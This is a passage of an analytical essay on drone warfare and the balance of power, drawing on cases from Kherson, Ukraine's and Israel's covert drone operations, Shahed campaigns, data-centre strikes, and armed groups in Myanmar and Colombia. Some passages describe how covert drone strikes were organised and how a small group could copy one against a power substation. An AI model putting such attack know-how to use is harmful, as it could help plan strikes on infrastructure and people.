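Residents get no official warning when a small drone crosses the river, a regional official told ABC News. A man from Antonivka told the commission that whenever he left the house he had to check the sky, listen for buzzing and be ready to run. He eventually moved away. Natalia Sergienko, who runs a humanitarian organisation in Kherson, heard a drone behind her while she was on the phone in late summer 2026 and reached a basement in time.

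Electronic detectors can warn people by picking up a drone's radio signals, but they miss fibre-optic drones. The jammers some vehicles carry are not much use against them either. As fibre-optic drones become more common around Kherson, residents rely more on hearing them, which may give only a few seconds' warning.

Ukrainians have hung nets over some roads in the region and put concrete shelters on the streets. A net can catch a drone before it reaches a car, but it protects only the road beneath it. It is unclear how many attacks the nets have stopped. A shelter helps only people who can reach it in time, and the commission found that many victims were older people who could not move quickly enough to escape.

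Staying indoors reduces the danger but does not remove it. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show drone pilots that somebody lived there. In several attacks the commission investigated, one drone broke a hole in a roof, a second dropped an explosive through it to start a fire, and others hovered overhead to keep people from putting the fire out. Pilots also attack ambulances and fire engines, so the injured wait longer for help and more houses burn down. A woman from a village in the Mykolaiv region lost her home in the third attack on it.

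Leaving the city is the surest protection for residents, but the commission believes the attackers want them to leave. Almost 80 per cent of the pre-war population of about 283,000 had left by September 2026, although some of them fled the original invasion, long before the drone campaign. That leaves about 60,000 people in the city. Mukhina's article says 140,000, but that figure probably covers the whole Ukrainian-held part of the region.

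### A civilian and a commander

Cheap drones let Russia target people in Kherson who had previously been too unimportant to attack one by one. No army would normally spend an expensive missile on one man selling vegetables, but a camera drone that can return for another bomb is cheap enough to use for such attacks several times a day. Under the distribution thesis, cheap weapons should let the weak reach people whom only states could reach before, but here they extended the reach of a powerful state.

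Residents could buy the same drones, but they would still have to find the people attacking them. Hobbes wrote that a weak man can kill a strong one by joining with others, and the only practical way for someone in Kherson to join with others is through the Ukrainian army. The army can put Russian pilots in serious danger. Only the generals above those pilots can order a ceasefire, and they face much less risk from small drones.

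The two states may still be vulnerable to each other's drones. Ukrainian drones kill Russian soldiers in very large numbers and also strike inside Russia. Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed in occupied Ukrainian territory in October 2026, and at least 59 in Russia. The UN monitors had verified only 12 civilian deaths in the occupied territory, because they have no access to it. For similar reasons, the commission could not determine whether Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians were true.

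This lack of access also weakens one of the Institute for the Study of War's main comparisons. The institute cites a UN finding that 95 per cent of the civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, even though the two armies had similar numbers of drones. The true share may be lower, but missing information is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given how many attacks Russian channels have published themselves.

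Ukraine's ability to hurt Russia has not deterred the attacks on Kherson. The October ceasefire is the best evidence that two states able to harm each other can also make a bargain that protects civilians. Russia and Ukraine agreed to it so that aid could enter and people could leave Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the river where about 2,000 of 24,000 residents remained. But mutual danger was not the only reason for the agreement. Kopaleishvili (2026), in *Oleshky Evacuees Reach Ukrainian-Controlled Territory Amid Local Ceasefire as Russian Strikes Continue*, credits mediation by Melania Trump, the US first lady. The ceasefire was due to last only until 1 November and applied only to the Kherson region. On its third day, a Russian strike killed at least 15 people at the railway station in Dnipro, outside that region.

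## Long-range strikes and the cost of stopping them

The small drones that hunt people in Kherson cannot fly far. In June 2025 two intelligence services got around that limit by each smuggling small drones into an enemy country and launching them close to their targets. Russia and Iran instead rely mostly on one-way attack drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Defenders can stop most of these, and cheap interceptor drones have greatly reduced the cost of each interception.

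### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 drones flew out of cargo trucks parked near air bases across Russia and attacked the bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, ran the operation under the name Spider's Web.

Ukraine spent more than 18 months planning Operation Spider's Web, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia, hid the drones in wooden cabins and loaded the cabins onto ordinary trucks. They hired Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, and told them where and when to park. The agents had left Russia by the time the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off.

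One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) notes that the SBU targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for one exploded on the way.

Pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile phone networks. These connections are slow and unreliable, so each drone carried ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that kept it steady between commands. According to the SBU, some drones lost contact and continued along a programmed route by themselves (Aviacionline, *SBU reveals footage from Operation "Spiderweb" against Russian bombers*). Ukrainian planners also studied Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and CSIS thinks they probably trained image-recognition software on these aircraft. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this software steered any drone into its target, so the available evidence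 suggests that AI helped the pilots rather than replacing them.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done more than $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that at most 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* cites analysts who studied satellite images and drone footage and whose estimates ranged from 12 to 23 aircraft damaged or destroyed. StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers* reports that a German general thought the attack had damaged about a tenth of Russia's strategic bombers. Russia's deputy foreign minister told the state news agency that the aircraft were only damaged and would be restored, but satellite images show burnt-out bombers.

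Ukraine probably destroyed between 10 and 15 aircraft, about a third of what it claimed to have hit. That is still a remarkable result for drones that cost $600 to $1,000 each, especially as Russia no longer builds some of these bombers. But the strikes did not end the missile attacks on Ukrainian cities or, according to The New Atlantis, change the attrition at the front.

### Israel's attack from inside Iran

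Twelve days later, Israel opened its bombing campaign against Iran with drones that it had hidden inside the country. The Mossad ran this part of the operation.

The Mossad planned the attack for more than a year, according to ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials interviewed by ProPublica. A former officer quoted in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) said the groundwork took at least three years, though that may include earlier spying. The Mossad smuggled in parts for hundreds of quadcopters in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025). It also recruited about 70 Iranians and citizens of neighbouring countries for the first wave and trained them for around five months, some of them on models built in Israel. At 3 am on 13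 June, the recruits attacked anti-aircraft batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles.

Israel used AI mainly to choose targets. An intelligence officer said that, starting the previous October, AI helped analysts sift large amounts of data on people and sites, while spies on the ground identified scientists and commanders. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* calls the drones autonomous but does not explain how they flew.

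The damage is harder to establish than in Russia. A senior Israeli official told ProPublica that the teams destroyed every battery assigned to them, while Iranian media reported that they missed and fled without their equipment. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that the attacks on launchers had probably hampered Iran's first retaliation. Israeli officials say their air force then bombed Iran for 11 days without losing a plane. But Israeli air strikes in October 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence, so outsiders cannot tell how much the drones contributed.

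Israel was also the stronger side in the air. More than 200 fighter aircraft followed the drones and caused most of the deaths and destruction, including the deaths of 11 nuclear scientists. The cheap drones helped an advanced air force attack a country that was already struggling to stop it.

One of the recruits, whom ProPublica calls S.T., comes closer to the weak party in the distribution thesis. His Israeli handlers said that he was a student from a working-class family and that an Iranian militia had arrested and tortured him. He later led a team that attacked an anti-aircraft battery near Tehran with modern weapons. But his confederate, in Hobbes's terms, was another sovereign. The Mossad found him, trained him for months, supplied the weapons and gave him a target that suited Israel's bombers.

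### What a group without a state could copy

The two operations suggest that distance no longer protects a target. States have long relied on the size of their territory for defense. Russia's size helped defeat Napoleon, and generals assumed that a base in Siberia was safe. The New Atlantis argues that a civilian who unknowingly drives a container of drones can now make a precision strike on such a place possible. It expects small groups to use this method to attack power stations, water plants and airliners.

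Much of the equipment is easy to get. Anyone can download the autopilot software ArduPilot, and the onboard computer can be a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The organisation is much harder to copy. The Mossad had contacts with smugglers in all seven countries that border Iran, and often with those countries' intelligence agencies. It used front companies for shipping and repeatedly tested its agents with lie detectors. The SBU kept its plan secret for a year and a half, unlike the plotters in Caracas.

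A domestic group would have no border to cross, and power stations and airfields, unlike a president, stay in one place. A small group could therefore plausibly attempt a small version of Spider's Web against a substation. It would still need explosives and a secure place to prepare, and it would probably surprise the government only once. After a first attack, the government could adopt CSIS's recommendations, which include stronger hangars and ways to keep attackers off the mobile network.

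The New Atlantis expects capable states to go much further, using AI to monitor communications and track everyone inside their borders. It compares the result to Hobbes's Leviathan. If this forecast is right, drones that threaten a state's property would also increase its power over its subjects.

### Shaheds over the Gulf and Ukraine

The Shahed-136 is much larger than the quadcopters in these operations. According to JINSA, an American think tank, it weighs about 200 kilograms and takes off from a rail on a pickup truck, which the crew can then drive away. A Shahed often costs $25,000 to $40,000, according to AGSI, which studies the Gulf states.

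Iran used these drones heavily in the war that began in February 2026. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before a ceasefire on 7 April, and that defenders intercepted about 90 per cent of them. Half of the drones, 2,210, went towards the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The Emirati defence ministry reported a slightly better interception rate. By 10 March the country had detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 1,385, or 94 per cent, while the other 90 fell inside its territory, according to Aletihad. Drones and missiles together had killed six people there and injured 122.

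If 10 per cent of the drones got through, about 440 did. Together with Iran's missiles, they disrupted the oil industry, cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent and stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Russia launched more than 10,000 similar drones at Ukraine in nearly the same period, and Ukraine intercepted a similar share, but the economic effects were much smaller. The Washington Institute attributes the difference to geography, because many critical targets in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites.

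American and Israeli bombing reduced the attacks but did not stop them. In early April Iran and its allies were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day, and they launched about 137 on the day of the ceasefire. The US military later estimated that it had damaged or destroyed as much as 85 per cent of Iran's drones and drone industry. Yet on 31 August *UAE Strongly Condemns Hostile Iranian Attack on the Country* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reported that Emirati defences had shot down another Iranian drone over the sea.

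This is good evidence that a weaker state can keep hurting its enemies while under heavy attack. But most of the harm fell on the Gulf states, which were closer to Iran and weaker than the United States. Iranian drones hit American bases in the region but could not reach American cities or the American leaders behind the war. Iran also had thousands of drones in stock, universities that worked on engines and guidance, and a powerful supplier. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that markings on wreckage in the UAE suggest at least one of the drones was built in Russia.

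The attacks in Ukraine have continued at a higher rate. Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, and Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent of them, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Roughly 46 a day were not stopped, though some of these would have been decoys, which Russia launches to distract the defenders.

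### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones also hit cloud data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to governments and companies, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

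Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. A month later they threatened other American technology companies by name, including Microsoft and Google, and Amazon's site in Bahrain was reportedly hit again the next day, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

The damage lasted into September, when AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centres). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying what they could still reach, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

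These data centres ran ordinary online services as well as AI, and no evidence suggests that their loss held back any leading AI company. Their loss does show that the hardware behind AI is exposed. A data centre is large and hard to hide, and its guards and fences are there to stop intruders, not drones. The threat may also have affected investment. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi where it was due to be the first tenant, though the newspaper's sources did not say that the drones were the reason. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground.

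This weakness matters for the concentration thesis because a ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI depends instead on a few big buildings and their power supply. An enemy state could attack those buildings, and perhaps a well-organised group inside the country could too. The ruler's best protection would be to keep copies somewhere else, as AWS customers did.

### Working out the cost-exchange ratio

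Officials and analysts often describe drones as cheap weapons that force defenders to waste expensive ones. A Patriot, an American air-defence missile, costs around $4 million, while Ukraine's interceptor drones typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, according to CSIS's study of the Gulf campaign. BISI's *The Shahed model* gives a range of $800 to $3,000 for the interceptors.

Suppose an attack drone costs $35,000 and defenders intercept 87 per cent of drones, a rate between Ukraine's 83 per cent in late November and the 90 per cent in the Iran war. Since 13 of every 100 drones get through, the attacker has to launch about 7.7 for each arrival and spends about $269,000. The defender intercepts the other 6.7 or so. If each interception takes one shot, the interceptions cost about $26.8 million with $4 million missiles and about $20,000 with $3,000 interceptor drones.

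The same calculation works for other prices. Let *c* be the price of an attack drone, *m* the price of a defensive shot, *p* the share of drones intercepted and *n* the number of shots per interception. For each drone that gets through, the attacker spends *c*/(1 − *p*) and the defender spends *nmp*/(1 − *p*). The cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, is therefore *nmp*/*c*.

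| Defender's weapon | Shots per interception | Defender's cost per arrival | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million missile | 1 | $26.8 million | 99 |
| $4 million missile | 2 | $53.5 million | 199 |
| $3,000 interceptor drone | 1 | $20,000 | 0.07 |
| $3,000 interceptor drone | 1.7 | $33,500 | 0.12 |

The last row allows for missed shots. Ukrainian officials say that interceptor drones succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At exactly 60 per cent, a defender needs about 1.7 drones per interception on average, and the ratio is still far below 1. If each interception takes one shot, the defender spends less than the attacker as long as a shot costs under about $40,000.

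At the other extreme, if defenders in the Iran war had fired one $4 million missile at every drone they stopped before the April ceasefire, they would have spent about $16 billion to stop an attack that cost Iran about $154 million in drones. They spent less on missiles because they also used fighter aircraft and electronic warfare. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the cost of the war's first 12 days at $16.5 billion.

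Interceptor missiles are also scarce, so even a country that can afford $4 million a shot may run out. An analyst told Middle East Eye that Ukraine at first relied on weapons such as the Patriot against Shaheds, but could not sustain this because the missiles were too expensive and too few. JINSA warns that even small, repeated waves of drones use up stocks that defenders cannot replace quickly.

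### Costs and benefits outside the ratio

A low ratio does not prove that the defender is winning, because the ratio can get worse as the defence improves. If defenders who use $4 million missiles raise their interception rate from 87 to 94 per cent, fewer than half as many drones get through, but the ratio rises from 99 to 107 because they fire more missiles.

Comparing only the prices of the weapons leaves out the value of what is being defended. Russia's A-50 radar planes are worth about $350 million each, so a $4 million missile that saved one would be a bargain, but the same missile would be wasted on a drone heading for an empty field. Israel often lets projectiles land in open areas for this reason, according to Middle East Eye.

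Interceptor drones also need a lot of supporting equipment and people. Defenders have to detect the attack, work out where each drone is going and send a crew that can reach it in time. Ukraine combines data from radar, microphones and cameras in shared software, and trains specialised units to use it. According to CSIS's study of the Gulf campaign, defenders also need communications that survive jamming, and constant updates as the attackers change their drones. Onboard AI can help an interceptor recognise its target and navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals.

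Mistakes can also be expensive. In the first week of Iran's attacks, Kuwaiti air defences misidentified three American F-15E fighters and shot them down. The ratio leaves out all of these costs, as well as the attacker's launch crews and factories and the bombs dropped on them in return.

An interceptor drone protects only the places it can reach before the attacker does, so a country as large as Ukraine needs crews along many possible routes. Interceptors would have been little use against Spider's Web, because its drones took off just outside the airfields and gave the defenders almost no time to react.

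### Interceptor drones by late 2026

By then, interceptor drones had become central to Ukraine's defence. According to Ukrainian officials cited by CSIS, the country produced more than 100,000 of them in 2025, and deliveries had reached nearly 950 a day that December. A month into the Iran war, Ukraine signed ten-year defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, and BISI expects it to export interceptor drones under them.

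Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* that interceptor drones and mobile gun crews now catch most slow drones. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share that interceptor drones catch on their own. The Armed Forces of Ukraine reported in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* that they stopped more than 4,800 Shaheds that month by all methods.

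Russia has responded by fitting Shaheds with jet engines, which make them much harder for a small drone to catch. About a third of these jets evaded interception in October (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). In the last week of November, jets made up nearly 60 per cent of Russia's long-range drones. Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). In total, 255 jets and about 70 other drones got past the defences.

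A jet was therefore about two and a half times as likely to get through. The comparison is rough because the slower group includes decoys. If it is about right, Russia gains from switching to jets as long as each one costs less than two and a half times as much as the older drone.

Ukraine seems to be catching up. On 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that his forces were now shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He described the remaining 20 per cent as "a bloody awful situation for us". All of these figures come from Ukraine's own forces, which have reason to present their defence as effective, though they also published the poor results for October.

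Interceptor drones don't help against ballistic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, or 8 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Cheap interceptors do free Patriots for use against these missiles. But an attacker who can afford ballistic missiles can still get past a defence built for drones, and armed groups without a state behind them can rarely afford them.

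### Who can afford a defensive network

At 950 a day and $3,000 each, interceptor drones alone would cost about $1 billion a year. Radars, software and crew wages would add to that. The Gulf states can pay for this from oil and gas revenue, and Ukraine can pay for it with help from its allies. A poor country with long borders would find it much harder.

An interceptor drone on its own is a democratic weapon by George Orwell's rule, but a national network of sensors, trained crews and constant software updates is expensive and complicated, so it favours governments, especially rich ones.

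A rebel army could buy interceptor drones too, and a few crews might protect its headquarters against slow drones. But without radar or a network of sensors, its fighters would often have to listen for engines, as people in Kherson do.

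## Armed groups with drones in Myanmar and Colombia

In the five years to December 2025, 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, used drones in at least one attack, and 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025. These figures come from *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) by ACLED, an organisation that records violent events around the world.

This is good evidence that drones have reached weaker actors, but it shows little about how much power those actors gained. ACLED counts a gang that dropped one grenade the same as a rebel army that has bombed towns for years. Hundreds of armed groups are fighting the military in Myanmar alone, so a few very divided countries may account for much of the total. The number of groups starting to use drones each year may already have peaked, although ACLED describes the total as growing exponentially since 2020.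 If 58 groups started in 2025, the other 411 started earlier, at a rate of up to about 100 a year over the previous four years.

Government forces took part in 74 per cent of the violent events that ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier.

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, several groups have armed drones but use them fairly rarely. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, counted at least 17 attacks since September 2023 by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and at least 12 since July 2024 by separatists in northern Mali. Attacks across Africa nearly tripled in 2025, but only to about 60, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. In May 2025, Islamic State fighters used one-way attack drones in an assault that killed 64 soldiers in Niger. Ukrainian military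 intelligence allegedly supplied and trained the Malian separatists, and a colonel linked to the separatists' drone operations later joined JNIM. A journalist whom Dass interviewed thought the attacks disrupted and demoralised government troops, but that small payloads limited the damage.

Armed groups in Myanmar and Colombia have used drones far more often. Most of the groups in Myanmar are trying to overthrow a dictatorship, while those in Colombia are fighting an elected government and one another over drug routes and mines.

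### How Myanmar's resistance got its drones

Myanmar is the best test so far of whether cheap drones can restrain a dictatorship. In February 2021 its military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, then killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many opponents of the coup formed armed groups and allied with ethnic armies, some of which had fought the state for decades. The military had jets, helicopters and artillery, and Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts its strength at 350,000. The new groups were short even of rifles and ammunition.

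Drones were easier to get. People in Myanmar already had experience with large Chinese agricultural drones, which can carry a mortar round instead of a tank of pesticide. The resistance bought these and smaller camera drones online, brought them across the borders with China and Thailand, and 3D-printed some parts. Many of the new fighters were young people from the cities who learned from videos and downloaded manuals. Supporters abroad sent money.

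ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported drone attack by Myanmar's resistance to December 2021. Specialised units followed, including Federal Wings, and the group Shar Htoo Waw trained other groups and supplied them with materials. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines which groups in Myanmar use drones, where, and against whom. It attributes the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, free information, informal networks for sharing knowledge, and improvised workshops.

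ACLED combined its records of violent events with 17 interviews, conducted between March and May 2025, with resistance members, soldiers who had turned against the junta, journalists and analysts. It recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups at over 600 places. The real number is higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place on the same day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle. ACLED ranks Myanmar third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. Arnold ranks Myanmar second because he treats Ukraine and Russia as one war.

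### What the drones helped the resistance win

At first, drones mainly helped the new groups survive. Fighters used them to attack checkpoints and outposts they could not have approached on foot, and videos of the attacks brought in recruits and donations.

The largest gains came after October 2023, when three experienced ethnic armies launched a joint offensive called Operation 1027 in the north-east. The military had fortified hilltops and towns there over decades. The rebels had no aircraft to bomb them, so they had spent months buying agricultural drones. They probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the campaign. A soldier who retreated from one battle told ACLED that the bombs came down "one batch after another like rain". Other groups then attacked elsewhere, and the resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By the end of the year it held over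 40 per cent of the country. The BBC estimated that the military had stable control of only 21 per cent, with much of the rest contested.

No other case comes as close to the ambitious form of the distribution thesis, but drones only partly explain the offensive's success. Arnold calls them essential, but also credits the military's exhaustion after almost three years of war, careful planning by the three armies, and the artillery they captured along the way. Many newer groups had drones too, but lacked the ammunition and coordination to take a fortified town. The weak needed what Hobbes called confederacy as well as a weapon, which fits the sceptics' argument, made before the war in Ukraine, that drones help well-organised forces most.

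The resistance also used drones against the junta's leaders. In April 2024 it attacked the military headquarters in the capital, Nay Pyi Taw. Four days later it launched five explosive drones at a regional command in Mawlamyine while the deputy commander-in-chief, Soe Win, was visiting. Arnold cites a report that one of several drone attacks on senior generals severely injured Soe Win. The junta kept fighting, even though an alliance of rebels may have come close to killing the second most powerful man in the country.

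### How the junta caught up

Myanmar's junta took more than two years to start buying cheap drones in bulk, whereas Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones within weeks. Arnold suggests that the junta saw little need for them because it already controlled the air, and that its purchasing was slow and centralised. It changed course because of Operation 1027. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and refitted them as bombers. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, with Chinese and Russian help, to train ordinary units. It also copied its opponents, building some explosive drones to designs much like theirs.

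Jamming probably hurt the resistance more than the junta's own drones did. By mid-2025 almost every major junta base had jammers that could block four radio channels up to 1,000 metres away, while most resistance drones could use only three. A small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones.

China then made replacements harder to buy. In September 2024 a junta minister asked China to stop drones and parts from reaching the resistance, and by November China was restricting them at the border. The price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 by 2025, partly because smugglers had to use longer routes and partly because Myanmar's currency had fallen. China had initially dealt with both sides, but it moved towards the junta once it feared that a collapse would endanger its pipelines and other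 investments. Although resistance groups had started using drones without any government's permission, their supply depended on China continuing to tolerate the trade.

By the middle of 2025, Myanmar's junta had the advantage in drones and was retaking towns and highways, though it had not recovered most of the territory it had lost. It also still needed soldiers, and its offensives used more than 70,000 new conscripts. But a very unpopular government whose troops often deserted stayed in power partly by using machines to make up for its lack of men. This gives the concentration thesis some support, though the junta also relied on jets, artillery and foreign help.

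Civilians suffered as the junta caught up in drone warfare. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 military drone strikes, killing at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. The true civilian share of deaths is probably lower, because ACLED's method leaves out strikes during battles, where more of the dead would be fighters. Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Health Care in Myanmar* (2026) identified 74 incidents in which armed drones affected health care between the coup and the end of 2025. Local resistance forces were responsible for most of the early incidents, and the military for most of those from 2024 onwards.

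Myanmar's resistance carried out nearly four fifths of the drone strikes that ACLED attributed to either it or the junta up to mid-2025. In the first eight weeks of 2026, the junta carried out 40 of the 55 strikes recorded in Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar*, and 26 of those 40 targeted civilians. The two organisations may count strikes differently, but that alone can't explain such a large reversal.

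Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group judged that Myanmar's junta had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, 2025). In June 2026 the junta said it had regained most of an important road through Sagaing (Burma News International, *Junta pushes offensive along Monywa–Kalewa Road*). That same month, resistance forces said they had used an explosive drone to destroy a military transport helicopter as it prepared to take off (Burma News International, *Mi-17 helicopter hit by drone strike in central Myanmar*).

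Some rebels have also learned to jam drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September the Arakan Army brought down large junta drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base. In November the junta began using FPV drones near the Thai border, after it had lost many infantrymen there and Thailand had complained about stray shells, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

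### Counting drone attacks in Colombia

In 2016 Colombia's government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest rebel army, and almost 14,000 fighters laid down their weapons. Some commanders kept fighting or later took up arms again. These dissidents now compete with the National Liberation Army (ELN), the Clan del Golfo and other groups for cocaine routes and illegal mines. In 2019 soldiers stopped two drones carrying explosives in the port of Tumaco, the first documented case of an armed group in Colombia using drones as weapons. Drone attacks remained rare until 2024.

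The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the increase:

| Year | Attacks recorded by ACLED | Attacks reported by the defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

The ministry's figures are higher than ACLED's, even though they cover fewer kinds of attack. According to UNMAS's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper from the UN's mine action service, the ministry's totals for 2024 and 2025 cover only "effective" attacks on the security forces, whereas ACLED also records attacks on rival groups and civilians. Most of the gap probably exists because ACLED's rules for combining strikes reduce its count, as they do in Myanmar, and because the ministry presumably hears from its own units about attacks in remote places that nobody else reports.

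The ministry's figure of 333 attacks in 2025 includes only those it judged to have hit their targets. These were 4 per cent of the 8,395 attacks with armed drones it counted that year, according to Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*. The larger figure may include many drones that never got close, but Colombian groups evidently fail far more often than they succeed.

Drone attacks in Colombia are increasing by every count. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 between January and September 2026, 95 per cent more than in the same months of 2025 (ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026)). B.T.'s *Guerillagrupper og regering skruer op for angreb i Colombia* (2026) cites a military document that puts the 2026 average at more than one attack a day, and reports that the ELN is blamed for most of them.

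### Who the drones have hit

Most of the attacks target police, army patrols and rival armed groups. In November 2026, for example, drones killed four soldiers on patrol in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border. A few days later, an attack on police in the nearby city of Cúcuta wounded three civilians, including a baby.

Colombia's defence ministry attributed 20 deaths and 297 injuries to drones in 2025. UNMAS attributes 464 military casualties in 2023 and 938 in 2025 to drones, but these figures must include other causes, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023. Drones probably account for a small share of deaths in the conflict, since clashes between rebels and the security forces killed 282 people, including civilians, in the first 100 days after President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 (ABC News' *Drone attack kills a soldier in northern Colombia as fighting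 intensifies* (2026)).

Colombia has no official count of civilians killed by drones. The first recorded drone death was that of Dylan Camilo Erazo Yela, a ten-year-old boy who was playing football in the town of El Plateado in July 2024 when a FARC dissident drone dropped a homemade bomb. Al Jazeera describes his death as apparently unintended. In May 2025 a 12-year-old boy and his mother died when an explosive fell on their house in Tibú during fighting between armed groups. Some overloaded drones release their bombs by accident. In Kherson, by contrast, pilots with good cameras have deliberately chased civilians.

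Armed groups in Colombia deliberately frighten civilians with drones. They fly them over villages to watch residents and community leaders, and people below cannot tell whether a drone is carrying a bomb. Some residents avoid going out to work, shop or fetch water.

### Whether the groups gained territory or bargaining power

Drones give Colombian armed groups a cheap way to guard territory they already hold, but the groups do not seem to have gained much new territory with them. The number of municipalities with drone attacks rose from 12 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but a group can bomb a police station without controlling the town. NBC News' *Growing use of deadly drones by Colombian militants terrifies residents* found that militants concentrated their attacks in areas where they were already stronger. UNMAS concludes that the groups want to control corridors for drugs and illegal mining, not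 defeat the army. The groups also use drones to watch coca fields, which people used to do on foot or by motorbike.

Catatumbo, the region around Tibú, looks most like Hobbes's war of every man against every man. In early 2025 the ELN and a FARC dissident group fought over it. Both had also been at war with the state. More than 80 people died, and at least 100,000 fled, over half the population. Many residents described systematic use of drones. But rival groups had been fighting there long before they had drones, and experts told Al Jazeera that Colombia's armed groups took up drones partly because they had split into so many factions. If so, anarchy was more a cause of the drones' spread than a result of it.

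Hobbes would expect people in this position to want a stronger government. In 2026 Colombians elected a president who has since ordered a military crackdown, but Al Jazeera reported shortly before the vote that drones had hardly featured in the campaign. The election is therefore weak evidence for Hobbes's prediction.

The armed groups have gained no obvious bargaining power either. President Gustavo Petro, who left office in August 2026, had offered them talks and ceasefires as part of his own peace policy. UNMAS thinks the rise in drone attacks in 2024 probably followed the suspension of one of those ceasefires. Petro's successor, de la Espriella, cancelled the talks and stepped up air strikes. Rebels then carried out 95 drone attacks on soldiers and police in 100 days, 75 per cent more than in the previous 100, and de la Espriella promised more military operations.

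This may be partly because the drones mostly kill soldiers, police officers and villagers in remote places, far from the politicians who decide whether to negotiate.

### Why Colombia has not caught up

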